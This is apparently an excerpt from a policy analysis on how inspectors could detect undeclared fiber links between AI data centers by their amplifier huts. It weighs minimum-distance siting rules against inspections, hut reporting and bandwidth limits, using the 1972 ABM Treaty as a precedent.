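A 700 km link with spans of up to 80 km has nine spans and eight huts. If p is 0.2, the result is:

1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup> = 0.83

A search that misses four out of five huts would still have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one hut on a link with eight, if the misses are independent. A short link has no huts, so searching for huts can't detect it.

The value of p is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If p is 0.05 per hut, the chance of detecting the same link falls to 34 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take 14 huts if p is 0.2, but 59 huts, or a link of almost 4,800 km, if p is 0.05.

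Under the model, inspectors are unlikely to detect a link on an existing route. They can easily notice all eight huts, but they have almost no chance of recognizing them as part of an undeclared link, so p is close to zero.

Independence is the weakest assumption for a new link. The same organization usually builds all the huts on a private route, so whatever hides one tends to hide the others:

- **One builder** makes the same decisions about secrecy everywhere. If it buys land through a shell company and calls the first hut a pump house, it will probably do so for all eight.
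- **One design** looks the same from the air at every site. Software that learned to recognize concrete buildings in fenced yards might miss every hut on a route that used roadside cabinets.
- **One records system** may contain all the files or none. A government that exempts a project from ordinary permits will presumably exempt the whole route.

With full dependence, inspectors notice either all eight huts or none, and the chance of finding the link stays at 20 percent however long it is. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all builders hide their huts perfectly, and that the other half leave each hut with an independent 40 percent chance of discovery. The average chance per hut is still 20 percent, but the chance of finding at least one of eight is:

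½ × (1 − 0.6<sup>8</sup>) + ½ × 0 = 0.49

More huts would barely help. The chance can never exceed 50 percent, because no amount of length exposes a perfect hider.

| Huts | Fiber length with 80 km spans | Independent | Half the builders hide perfectly | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 80 km | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80–160 km | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 240–320 km | 49% | 39% | 20% |
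| 8 | 640–720 km | 83% | 49% | 20% |
| 12 | 960–1,040 km | 93% | 50% | 20% |

Some of the factors that affect detection vary from hut to hut. One hut may have a curious neighbour, and another may stand in open ground where a satellite photographs it the week it arrives. In the United States, fragmented records make a national search tedious, but they also make each hut's chance of detection more independent of the others'. To hide eight huts in eight counties, a builder needs eight planning offices to overlook or misfile its applications. In a country where one ministry controls both the cable and the records, a single decision could hide the whole route.

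Inspectors notice an average of 1.6 of the eight huts under any of the three assumptions about dependence. But if detections are fully dependent, inspectors who find one hut find all eight, which is enough to trace the route from end to end.

Huts matter less when inspectors have other evidence. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of discovering a link at its terminal sites, independent of whether they detect its huts. If the chance of detecting each hut is also independent of the others, they would find half of all short links and 92 percent of new 700 km links. If the terminal sites alone gave them a 95 percent chance, the huts would raise the figure for the 700 km links only to 99 percent. Huts are therefore most useful where inspectors can't enter the data centers.

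### How many existing links need no hut

The formula gives zero for a link without huts, so it matters how common such links are. Abdu Jyothi (2021) provides a rough count in *Solar Superstorms*. She wanted to know how many cables a severe solar storm might disable. The storm would damage the powered repeaters rather than the fiber, so she estimated how many repeaters each cable had.

If repeaters are 150 km apart, 258 of the 542 long-haul links in her American data (48 percent) and 8,443 of the 11,737 land links in her worldwide data (72 percent) need no repeater. Even a perfect search for huts would therefore miss these links.

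Abdu Jyothi's storm model uses the same rule as the detection formula: a cable counts as dead if at least one of its repeaters fails. When each repeater had a 1 percent chance of failing, 14.9 percent of submarine cables failed but only 1.7 percent of American land cables did. The submarine cables had 22.3 repeaters on average and the American land cables had 1.7. If we replace a repeater failing with a hut attracting an inspector's attention, most land links have too few huts for the repeated chances to make detection much more likely.

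These counts have several weaknesses as a guide to AI links. The data are older than the 2021 paper, so they leave out the routes that companies have since built for AI. The American map gave only approximate locations and no lengths, so Abdu Jyothi used the driving distance between the ends of each link. This is sensible because the cables mostly follow roads, but it will be wrong for cables along railways and pipelines. The worldwide map draws on sources of varying quality and includes short-haul links, which probably explains much of the difference between 48 and 72 percent.

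The 150 km spacing is long for cables on land, where huts usually stand 80 to 100 km apart. It is the upper end of the 50 to 150 km range that Abdu Jyothi gives for working cables. An average of 1.7 repeaters on 542 links comes to about 920 for the whole United States, but Lumen alone has more than 1,000 huts. Some of that gap may come from operators keeping separate huts along the same route. The error from assuming 150 km is smaller for single-span links, which can cover about 120 km with standard equipment. The share of American links that need no hut is therefore probably below 48 percent, but Abdu Jyothi doesn't report the count for a shorter spacing.

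Such a map shows a cable across several states as a chain of links between towns. Each link may be shorter than 150 km and "need no repeater", but the light must still pass through an amplifier in every town. The count therefore exaggerates how many distant places a cable can connect without powered equipment in between. But if that equipment sits in a telephone exchange in town, an inspector looking for roadside huts would still miss it.

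### How far apart linked AI sites are

Few developers publish the distances between the sites they use for training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, but that the exact distances aren't publicly known. The best-documented cases range from sites in neighbouring towns to sites in cities more than 1,000 km apart.

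The next table gives the estimated number of huts for each pair. Where the fiber length is unknown, the estimate uses 1.4 times the direct distance, the ratio on the St. Louis–Tulsa route. A link of up to 120 km counts as a single span, and longer links are divided into spans of 80 to 100 km.

| Sites | Distance apart | Estimated or reported fiber | Likely huts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha | 24 km | 34 km | 0 |
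| Google, a fourth site in the same region | 80 km | 112 km | 0 or 1 |
| China Telecom, first trial | up to 120 km | 120 km | 0 or 1 |
| China Telecom, second trial | about 65 km | 500 km, looped | 0 to 6 |
| Nvidia trial, Chicago and Ashburn | 1,000 km | 1,400–2,100 km | 13 to 26 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin and Atlanta | 1,130 km | 1,580 km | 15 to 19 |

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes a link between Dublin and Galway that researchers used to imitate a connection between two data centers. The link has 280 km of fiber, about 1.5 times the 185 km straight-line distance between the cities, and it is divided into five spans by four in-line amplifiers. The formula would predict two or three huts for that length of fiber, one or two fewer than the link has. Zayo's route from Oregon to Nevada also has slightly more huts than the formula predicts, so the numbers in the table are probably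 a little low for the long links.

#### Sites in one region

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, identified Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska as one of the company's two main regions with several data centers. Three of the sites are about 15 miles (24 km) from one another, and a fourth is about 50 miles (80 km) away. This outside analysis doesn't show which sites have trained a model together. If they do train models together, the three closest could exchange data without an amplifier hut, and the link to the fourth would be near the longest distance fiber can cover without one.

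Operators also have a technical reason to keep sites close. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a study by Corning, simulates how well two AI clusters can exchange data while they continue calculating, and finds that the best distance between them is 10 to 100 km. With a typical detour in the fiber route, sites less than about 85 km apart would need no hut. Most of the study's preferred range is therefore too short for huts to help an inspector, although Corning sells fiber and a simulation is weaker evidence than a working system.

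#### The Chinese trials

China Telecom's long-distance trials are less useful as examples of distant sites than their headlines suggest. In the first, the company trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips over 120 km of installed fiber, at over 95 percent of the speed of a single site, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom achieves 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to describe the same project and places the two data centers 120 km apart.

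But MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* says the network used several loopbacks, meaning the signal travelled back and forth between the sites to make up the distance. If so, the buildings were much closer together than 120 km.

The second trial definitely used a loop. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports a 500 km optical path between Wuqing, in Tianjin, and Yinghai, in Beijing, which are only about 65 km apart on a map. An ordinary 500 km route would need four to six huts, but a looped signal repeatedly returns to its starting point, so the amplifiers could all have been inside the two terminal sites. The trial shows that training can tolerate 500 km of fiber, with 97 to 99 percent of single-site performance, but it doesn't show what an ordinary route of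 that length looks like on the ground.

Smaller experiments also use distances near the limit of a single span. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) connected 64 Huawei chips in three data center regions over 120 km, at a total of 3.2 terabits per second. China Telecom's 500 km trial used the same data rate, which would fit on four wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second.

The need for reliability could make some long links easier to detect. In China Telecom's tests, breaks of more than 100 milliseconds risked slowing or stopping the training run, according to MEA Tech Watch, so the company added a system that reroutes the light within 50 milliseconds. Rerouting around a cut cable requires a second path. A developer that built two separate 700 km routes would have sixteen huts instead of eight, and the chance of noticing at least one would rise from 83 to 97 percent if the chance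 of noticing each hut were independent of the others. An evader could build only one route and restart the run after each break.

China also has a much larger research network. Gizmodo, citing Chinese state media, reports 55,000 km of optical links across 40 cities and quotes the project's director as claiming that the linked centers reach 98 percent of a single center's efficiency. He gives no distances for any training run. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) appears to describe the same network, presenting it as a general test facility, and mentions an experiment with 72 TB of data from a radio telescope. In the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example, a site would send that much data in about nine minutes.

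With ordinary spans, 55,000 km of fiber would need about 550 to 690 powered sites, including those in the cities. The search for Chinese siting records found none of them. For an analyst working from abroad with public documents, p may be close to zero even when there are many huts.

#### Links between distant cities

Nvidia split the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, with 1,536 chips at each site. Together, the two sites ran at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same total number of chips. Nvidia gives the distance as about 1,000 km and the round-trip delay as 21 milliseconds. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, that delay corresponds to 2,100 km of fiber in each direction, about twice the direct distance. Network equipment may account for some of the extra delay, or the traffic may have been routed through another city.

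The fiber between Chicago and Ashburn probably passes 13 to 26 huts, but Nvidia used existing data centers in Oracle's cloud and doesn't mention building a cable. The trial was therefore most likely the second of the four cases, a long link on an existing route. An inspector watching every hut between the two cities might have seen nothing unusual while the model was training.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites are the clearest example of a permanent long link between large AI sites. The Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft chose such distant locations because of land and power, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as working together on single training jobs. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft had finished its first Wisconsin data center by June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings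 online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026), and ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reports that it is connected to the Atlanta site.

At the usual spacing, a typical cable between the two would have 15 to 19 huts. At 71.5 km, the average spacing on Zayo's route from Oregon to Nevada, it would have 22. If each of 15 huts had an independent 20 percent chance of being noticed, the chance of at least one being noticed would be 96 percent.

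That calculation applies only if Microsoft built the whole route for this purpose. Microsoft says it laid some of the fiber for its AI network recently and acquired the rest years ago. *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added over 120,000 fiber miles in a year, enough for about 120 fibers along a single 1,580 km route. Microsoft has not published how many kilometres of trench it dug or how many huts it added, so the Fairwater link could be mostly new or mostly old.

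#### A network with many sites

Future training runs may use more than two sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, describes how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over 23 data centers in the eastern United States, next to power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect them. If the sites were evenly spaced along the ring, each of the 23 links would be about 209 km long and need two huts, for a total of 46.

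The power plants on Epoch AI's list are very unevenly spaced (two in Georgia are about 300 metres apart), so some links would be short and others would need more than two huts. An inspector who found the long links could follow the cable to the sites that the short ones connect.

A developer has little financial reason to avoid huts in such a network. Epoch AI estimates that amplifiers would add $500 to $1,000 per kilometre, or $2.4 to $4.8 million in total, to a network costing about $410 million. That seems low for 46 complete buildings with land and generators, and Epoch AI calls the costs highly variable. Even at ten times the estimate, the amplifiers would still cost little compared with the data centers.

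Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get enough power, and to split training runs only when they can't. An evader has different priorities and can choose two sites 50 km apart, connect them through existing ducts and accept whatever power is available there. The real sites more than 1,000 km apart belong to companies that had no reason to hide them.

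## What would a minimum-distance rule achieve?

An evader can place two sites 50 km apart and link them without any huts. A minimum-distance rule would remove that option for sites that inspectors know about, because a private cable between two of them would need several powered huts along it. The rule would not help against a site that inspectors haven't found or a link that runs through a carrier's existing huts, and it would barely slow training.

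### Two forms of the rule

The separation form of the rule requires large AI sites to be at least some distance D apart. The counting form allows them anywhere, but treats sites closer together than D as one site under the agreement's limit on computing.

Suppose the limit is 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, D is 360 km, and an operator has two sites of 8,000 each, 50 km apart. The separation form would require the operator to close or move one of them. The counting form would add the two together, for a total of 16,000, and the operator could comply by removing 6,000.

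No published AI proposal appears to contain either form of the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into 34 categories, none of which is a minimum distance between sites. This isn't conclusive, because the paper merges similar measures, and one proposal alone lists up to a hundred measures. The closest category is limits on bandwidth or delay, which five of the eight proposals include.

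The notes to the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies discuss a different kind of distance rule, which would require AI sites to be located away from cities. The drafters decided against it, partly because modern data centers are already often near cities.

The counting form of a minimum-distance rule would only require inspectors to measure how far apart the sites are. Under the definition that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors may have to prove how fast a link between two groups of chips is or what it is used for.

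Rows of sites would complicate the count. If sites A, B and C are in a row, spaced 300 km apart, B is within 360 km of both the others, but A and C are 600 km apart. If all three count as one site, a chain of sites across a continent could too. If A and B instead share one limit and B and C share another, a small site at B could still connect large ones at A and C. An agreement would have to state which method applies.

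### How far apart the sites would have to be

By the earlier formula for counting huts, a link needs at least k powered sites between its ends if its fiber length L is more than k times the longest workable span S:

L > k × S

An agreement can set the straight-line distance between two sites but not the length of a cable that nobody has declared. The rule therefore has to work even for a builder who avoids the usual detours and lays an almost straight cable:

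D > k × S

To ensure that a link has at least three powered sites along it, the minimum distance D must exceed 360 km if the longest span is 120 km, the limit for standard equipment. If the longest span is 250 km, D must exceed 750 km. Laboratory systems with hollow-core fiber have already exceeded 250 km in a single span.

Requiring three huts is a compromise. In the earlier model, inspectors have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each hut, so they have a 49 percent chance of noticing at least one of three. Requiring eight huts would raise that to 83 percent, but D would then have to exceed 960 km with 120 km spans, or 2,000 km with 250 km spans.

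The next table shows how longer spans would weaken a rule that sets a fixed minimum distance. The last two columns give the number of powered sites that a straight cable would need if D were just over 360 or 750 km.

| Longest span | Basis | D needed for three sites | Sites forced by 360 km | Sites forced by 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km | Standard equipment | 360 km | 3 | 6 |
| 160 km | Hollow-core fiber in production, cautious estimate | 480 km | 2 | 4 |
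| 200 km | Hollow-core trial on a live Chinese network | 600 km | 1 | 3 |
| 250 km | Hollow-core laboratory systems | 750 km | 1 | 3 |
| 400 km | Ordinary fiber with remote pumping, lower capacity | 1,200 km | 0 | 1 |
| 600 km | Calculation for the best laboratory fiber | 1,800 km | 0 | 1 |

A minimum distance of 360 km would be adequate for today's ordinary links. But a builder who could use 200 km spans would need only one powered site at that distance, and would need none if 400 km spans were workable.

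The 400 km row reflects existing technology, since submarine operators already run spans of about that length. The relevant span is the longest one that can carry the evader's traffic. An evader might need only two wavelengths, so that span may be much longer than a commercial carrier would choose.

Negotiators could put the formula in the agreement instead of a fixed number and ask a technical body to update S. But operators can't easily move a data center when D changes. If D rose from 360 to 750 km, two lawful sites 500 km apart would break the rule. Exempting existing sites would protect their owners, but it would also exempt the pairs that better fiber had just made easier to link secretly. Starting with a large D would avoid this problem but cost operators more from the beginning.

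### How much delay distance adds

Distance would also delay the exchange of gradients, but by too little to make joint training much less attractive. At about 5 microseconds per kilometre, 500 km of fiber adds 2.5 milliseconds in each direction, or 5 milliseconds for a round trip. That would lengthen the ten-second training step in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example by 0.05 percent.

The sites would have to be 100,000 km apart for a single round trip to add one second, or 10 percent. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart along the surface, and even that distance would add only 0.2 seconds, or 2 percent.

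Some exchanges need more than one round trip. Twenty sites in a ring need 38 transfers in sequence, 19 for each of the two trips around it. With 500 km of fiber between neighbours, the extra delay is:

38 × 2.5 ms = 95 ms

That delay is about 1 percent of a ten-second step. Badly designed software could increase it to half a second, for example by splitting the gradients of two sites into 100 parts and waiting for each part to finish before starting the next. Sending the parts without waiting would avoid most of the added delay.

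Delay would matter much more if the developer split each layer of the model between the sites, because the chips would have to exchange intermediate results many times in each step. With 400 exchanges in sequence, a distance of 500 km would add two seconds to each step. Keeping a complete copy of the model at each site avoids these exchanges.

Over a slow connection, distance accounts for little of the time it takes to send a large amount of data. *Controlled Periodic Synchronization for Efficient Data-Parallel Training* (2026) describes training models in France on eight GPUs, four in Nancy and four at Sophia, near Nice. The sites are about 570 km apart, so the round trip over a straight fiber would take 5.7 milliseconds. The measured round trip was about 16.6 milliseconds, presumably because of an indirect route and delays in network equipment. Sophia's network connection ran at only 1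 gigabit per second, so sending one gigabyte would take eight seconds, almost 500 times as long as the measured round trip.

Researchers are also finding ways to use slow connections more efficiently. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes devices that copy a site's update only where the network branches, and others that add up incoming updates before they reach a site. Each site would then send and receive less data. If this worked at scale, it would ease the capacity shortage, which limits distant sites far more than delay does.

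### What the rule would expose

The rule would be most useful against an operator that secretly links two declared sites, each within the limit, to train one model. If the sites were 20 km apart, a crew might connect them through city ducts in a few days. With a minimum distance D of just over 360 km, a private link over ordinary fiber would need hundreds of kilometres of cable, plus land and electricity for at least three amplifier sites.

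Many more people would know about the link. The operator would have to deal with landowners, electricity companies and construction crews at each powered site, and with landowners along the cable route. Any of them might talk, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers. A government could involve fewer outsiders by using military engineers and public land, but it would still have to keep those engineers quiet.

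Outsiders could easily check whether declared sites follow the rule. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, and anyone with access to it could calculate the distances between sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find undeclared sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones.

That gap matters because the rule would not work against a hidden site. An evader that conceals 5,000 chips has already broken the agreement and has no reason to obey a rule about where to put them. It could place the hidden site 20 km from a declared one and connect the two without an amplifier hut.

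Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the agreement, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the first two to remain feasible as violations come to require less computing, but not the third. A distance rule would help only with monitored sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten already expect other measures to be sufficient.

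The number of chips at unknown locations suggests how large the gap might be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which identified facilities containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could check through public sources, so governments could presumably locate many more. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in, and nobody can measure the distance between buildings without knowing where they are.

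The cost of a long link probably wouldn't deter a government. At the $85,000 per kilometre implied by Epoch AI's design for a 4,800 km network, a 360 km link would cost around $31 million. The chips at two sites with 5,000 H100s each would cost over $300 million at 2025 prices, so the link would add about a tenth to that.

### Ways around the rule

An operator could lease a wavelength on an existing route, which needs no new huts. The rule would make that link longer without making it more visible.

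The agreement could require carriers to report any customer that leases a connection between two AI sites. This would close much of the gap if the carriers complied. But this requirement would work just as well for sites 20 km apart, so it doesn't depend on a minimum distance.

A builder could also put amplifiers in permitted buildings. Suppose a company has two large sites 400 km apart and a small data center halfway between them. With hollow-core fiber that can run 200 km without amplification, the small data center could house the only amplifiers on the link. With ordinary fiber, the amplifiers could go in three telephone exchanges or electricity substations spaced 100 km apart. Inspectors could visit all the company's own buildings but would find it harder to justify searching every carrier's or electric utility's equipment room.

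A third way around the rule is to keep each site too small for it to apply. If "large" meant more than 1,000 chips, an evader could build sites of 999 chips as close together as it liked. Scher and Thiergart warn that counting by data center is imprecise because developers can pool chips from many places. The counting form handles this better if it also adds up small sites, but then the agreement has to cover every one of them. Lowering the threshold in the separation form would soon become impractical, because at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, one small cluster could prevent anyone else from having another within hundreds of kilometres.

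### What compliance would cost

The separation form conflicts with how companies already build. If D were above 80 km, only one of Google's four sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha could remain a large site. Negotiators could exempt existing sites, but the exemption would cover many of the clusters where secret short links are easiest to make. The counting form would let the buildings stay but limit their combined computing.

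Companies have practical reasons to put sites near one another. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) argues that construction times, permits and electricity supply were pushing single-site training to its limits. At the time, the largest training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs, and companies were planning clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. When one site runs out of power, an operator may want to build a second nearby, where it already has staff and fiber. In Corning's simulation, the best distance between two linked clusters was 10 to 100 km, well below either version of D.

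A little geometry shows how few large sites the separation form would permit. Sites fit most closely in a triangular pattern, where each one takes up:

area per site = (√3 ÷ 2) × D²

The 48 contiguous American states cover about 8 million km². If D were 360 km, they would have room for around 70 large sites, plus a few more because sites can be right at the edge. If D were 750 km, they would have room for about 16. Limited access to power lines, water and suitable land would reduce both numbers.

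Small countries would have the least choice. Belgium is less than 300 km across and could have only one large site. Germany could have two sites 750 km apart, but only near opposite ends of the country. Its government might reasonably object that the United States could have many more simply because it is larger. A treaty would also have to specify whether the rule applies between sites in neighbouring countries, since cables can cross borders.

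The rule might even make undeclared huts harder to pick out. Companies connecting their sites lawfully would have to use longer cables, and some would build new ones, leaving inspectors with more ordinary huts to check. Requiring companies to declare these links would help only with huts that served no one else.

### The 1,300 km in the 1972 ABM Treaty

Arms control offers a precedent for a minimum distance between permitted sites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's missiles. It allowed each country two deployment areas, one around its capital and the other around silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area had a radius of 150 km and could contain up to 100 interceptors.

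The distance rule appears in an agreed statement, not in the treaty's articles. The heads of the two delegations initialled the statement on 26 May 1972, the day the treaty was signed. It requires at least 1,300 km between the centers of a country's two areas, which leaves at least 1,000 km between their edges (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972).

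The separation was meant to prevent "any effective regional defense zone or the beginnings of a nationwide system", according to a summary published with the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes the separation as a way to prevent a regional defense.

The comparison with missile defense fails for AI sites because distance wouldn't stop them from working together. An interceptor can protect only the area within its reach, so distance directly limited what two missile-defense sites could do together. Two AI sites 1,300 km apart can still train one model, with a delay of about 13 milliseconds per round trip. The distance could, however, help inspectors notice a link between them.

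The missile-defense sites were also easier to watch than AI computing sites. They had large radars and launchers in fixed positions, and the treaty banned mobile systems. Each country could check with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. AI chips sit inside ordinary-looking buildings, and a truck can move thousands of them.

The separation also required little change from either country. The U.S. Army says in its history of the agreement that the treaty largely "validated the status quo". The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow, and the United States was building one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, about 1,900 km from Washington. The State Department (1972) said that the United States would have to abandon a second complex it was building in Montana, but that neither country had started building the other area the treaty allowed it. A minimum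 distance for AI sites, by contrast, would affect many operating data centers.

The 1,300 km rule was never really tested, because a 1974 protocol reduced each country to one deployment area, leaving no second area to keep apart. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew, according to NTI. The precedent shows that two rival powers could agree on a minimum distance, but not that such a rule works over many years.

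Other parts of the ABM Treaty may be more useful to AI negotiators. One agreed statement required the two countries to discuss new limits if missile defenses based on "other physical principles" appeared. An AI agreement could require similar talks if a new type of fiber greatly lengthened the workable span. The treaty also banned deliberate concealment that would impede satellite checks, but it didn't require changes to normal construction practices. A comparable provision in an AI agreement could bar builders from disguising a hut as a pump house while still allowing windowless concrete buildings.

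The treaty also set up a commission where the two countries could question each other about ambiguous activity. According to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned there either stopped or seemed less worrying once more information was available. Parties to an AI agreement could use a similar commission to ask about an unexplained hut.

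### Inspecting sites and reporting huts

Other rules could address the same risk without making companies move data centers. The table compares them for three kinds of undeclared link.

| Rule | New private cable between known sites | Leased wavelength between known sites | Link to a hidden site | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites at least 360 km apart | Forces several powered sites | Little help | No help | Closing, moving or shrinking sites |
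| Nearby sites count as one, with inspections | Inspectors can check the fibers and the workload | Same | Inspectors can examine the known end | Access to data centers |
| Operators report new huts | Makes an unreported hut suspicious | No help | Helps only if the link needs new huts | Reports from carriers |

A rule that counted and inspected nearby sites together would need a much smaller D. The most natural choice is one span, about 120 km with standard equipment, because sites within that distance can be linked without a hut. Google's four sites would stay where they are, count as one and share a single limit. Inspectors would visit all four without having to prove that a secret cable connected them. Better fiber would still require a larger D, but doubling the span would raise it from 120 to 240 km rather than from 360 to 720 km.

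Inspectors inside the data centers could also check links of any length. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that could be added quickly to existing sites. Network taps would record traffic, and computers that each side trusts would repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The design is still at the working-paper stage, and operators would have to let a rival country's equipment into their data centers.

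A simpler option is to limit how much data machines can exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between machines that answer users' requests. They estimate that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second (8 megabits) would prevent training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. At that speed, one set of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take:

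1.342 TB ÷ 1 MB per second ≈ 15.5 days

A separation of 500 km would add 5 milliseconds to the same exchange. The bandwidth limit also has weaknesses, since monitors would have to cover every connection and resist tampering, and loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit. The researchers tested it on only four chips. Still, the limit acts directly on the communication that training needs, and it works equally well at any distance.

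Inspectors at known sites can't find a hidden one unless some evidence points to it, such as an unexplained fiber leaving the building. Requiring operators to report huts could provide such evidence outside the data centers. Operators would give the location, owner, electrical load and cable route of each new powered site, and inspectors would compare the reports with satellite images and land records. Planning files in the United States already contain much of this information, so reporting should add little work for commercial carriers.

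Reporting would also make it easier to interpret a hut. In the earlier example, finding an ordinary hut left the chance of an undeclared link at 2 percent. Now suppose that half of all routes with an undeclared link have an unreported hut, compared with 2 percent of other routes, where the carrier simply forgot the paperwork. Finding an unreported hut would raise the suspicion to:

(0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 34 percent

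The percentages are illustrative, and the result depends on how carefully ordinary carriers report. If 10 percent of other routes had an unreported hut, finding one would raise the suspicion only to about 9 percent. The agreement would also have to cover amplifiers in cabinets, substations and telephone exchanges, since a builder could otherwise avoid reporting by not using a hut.
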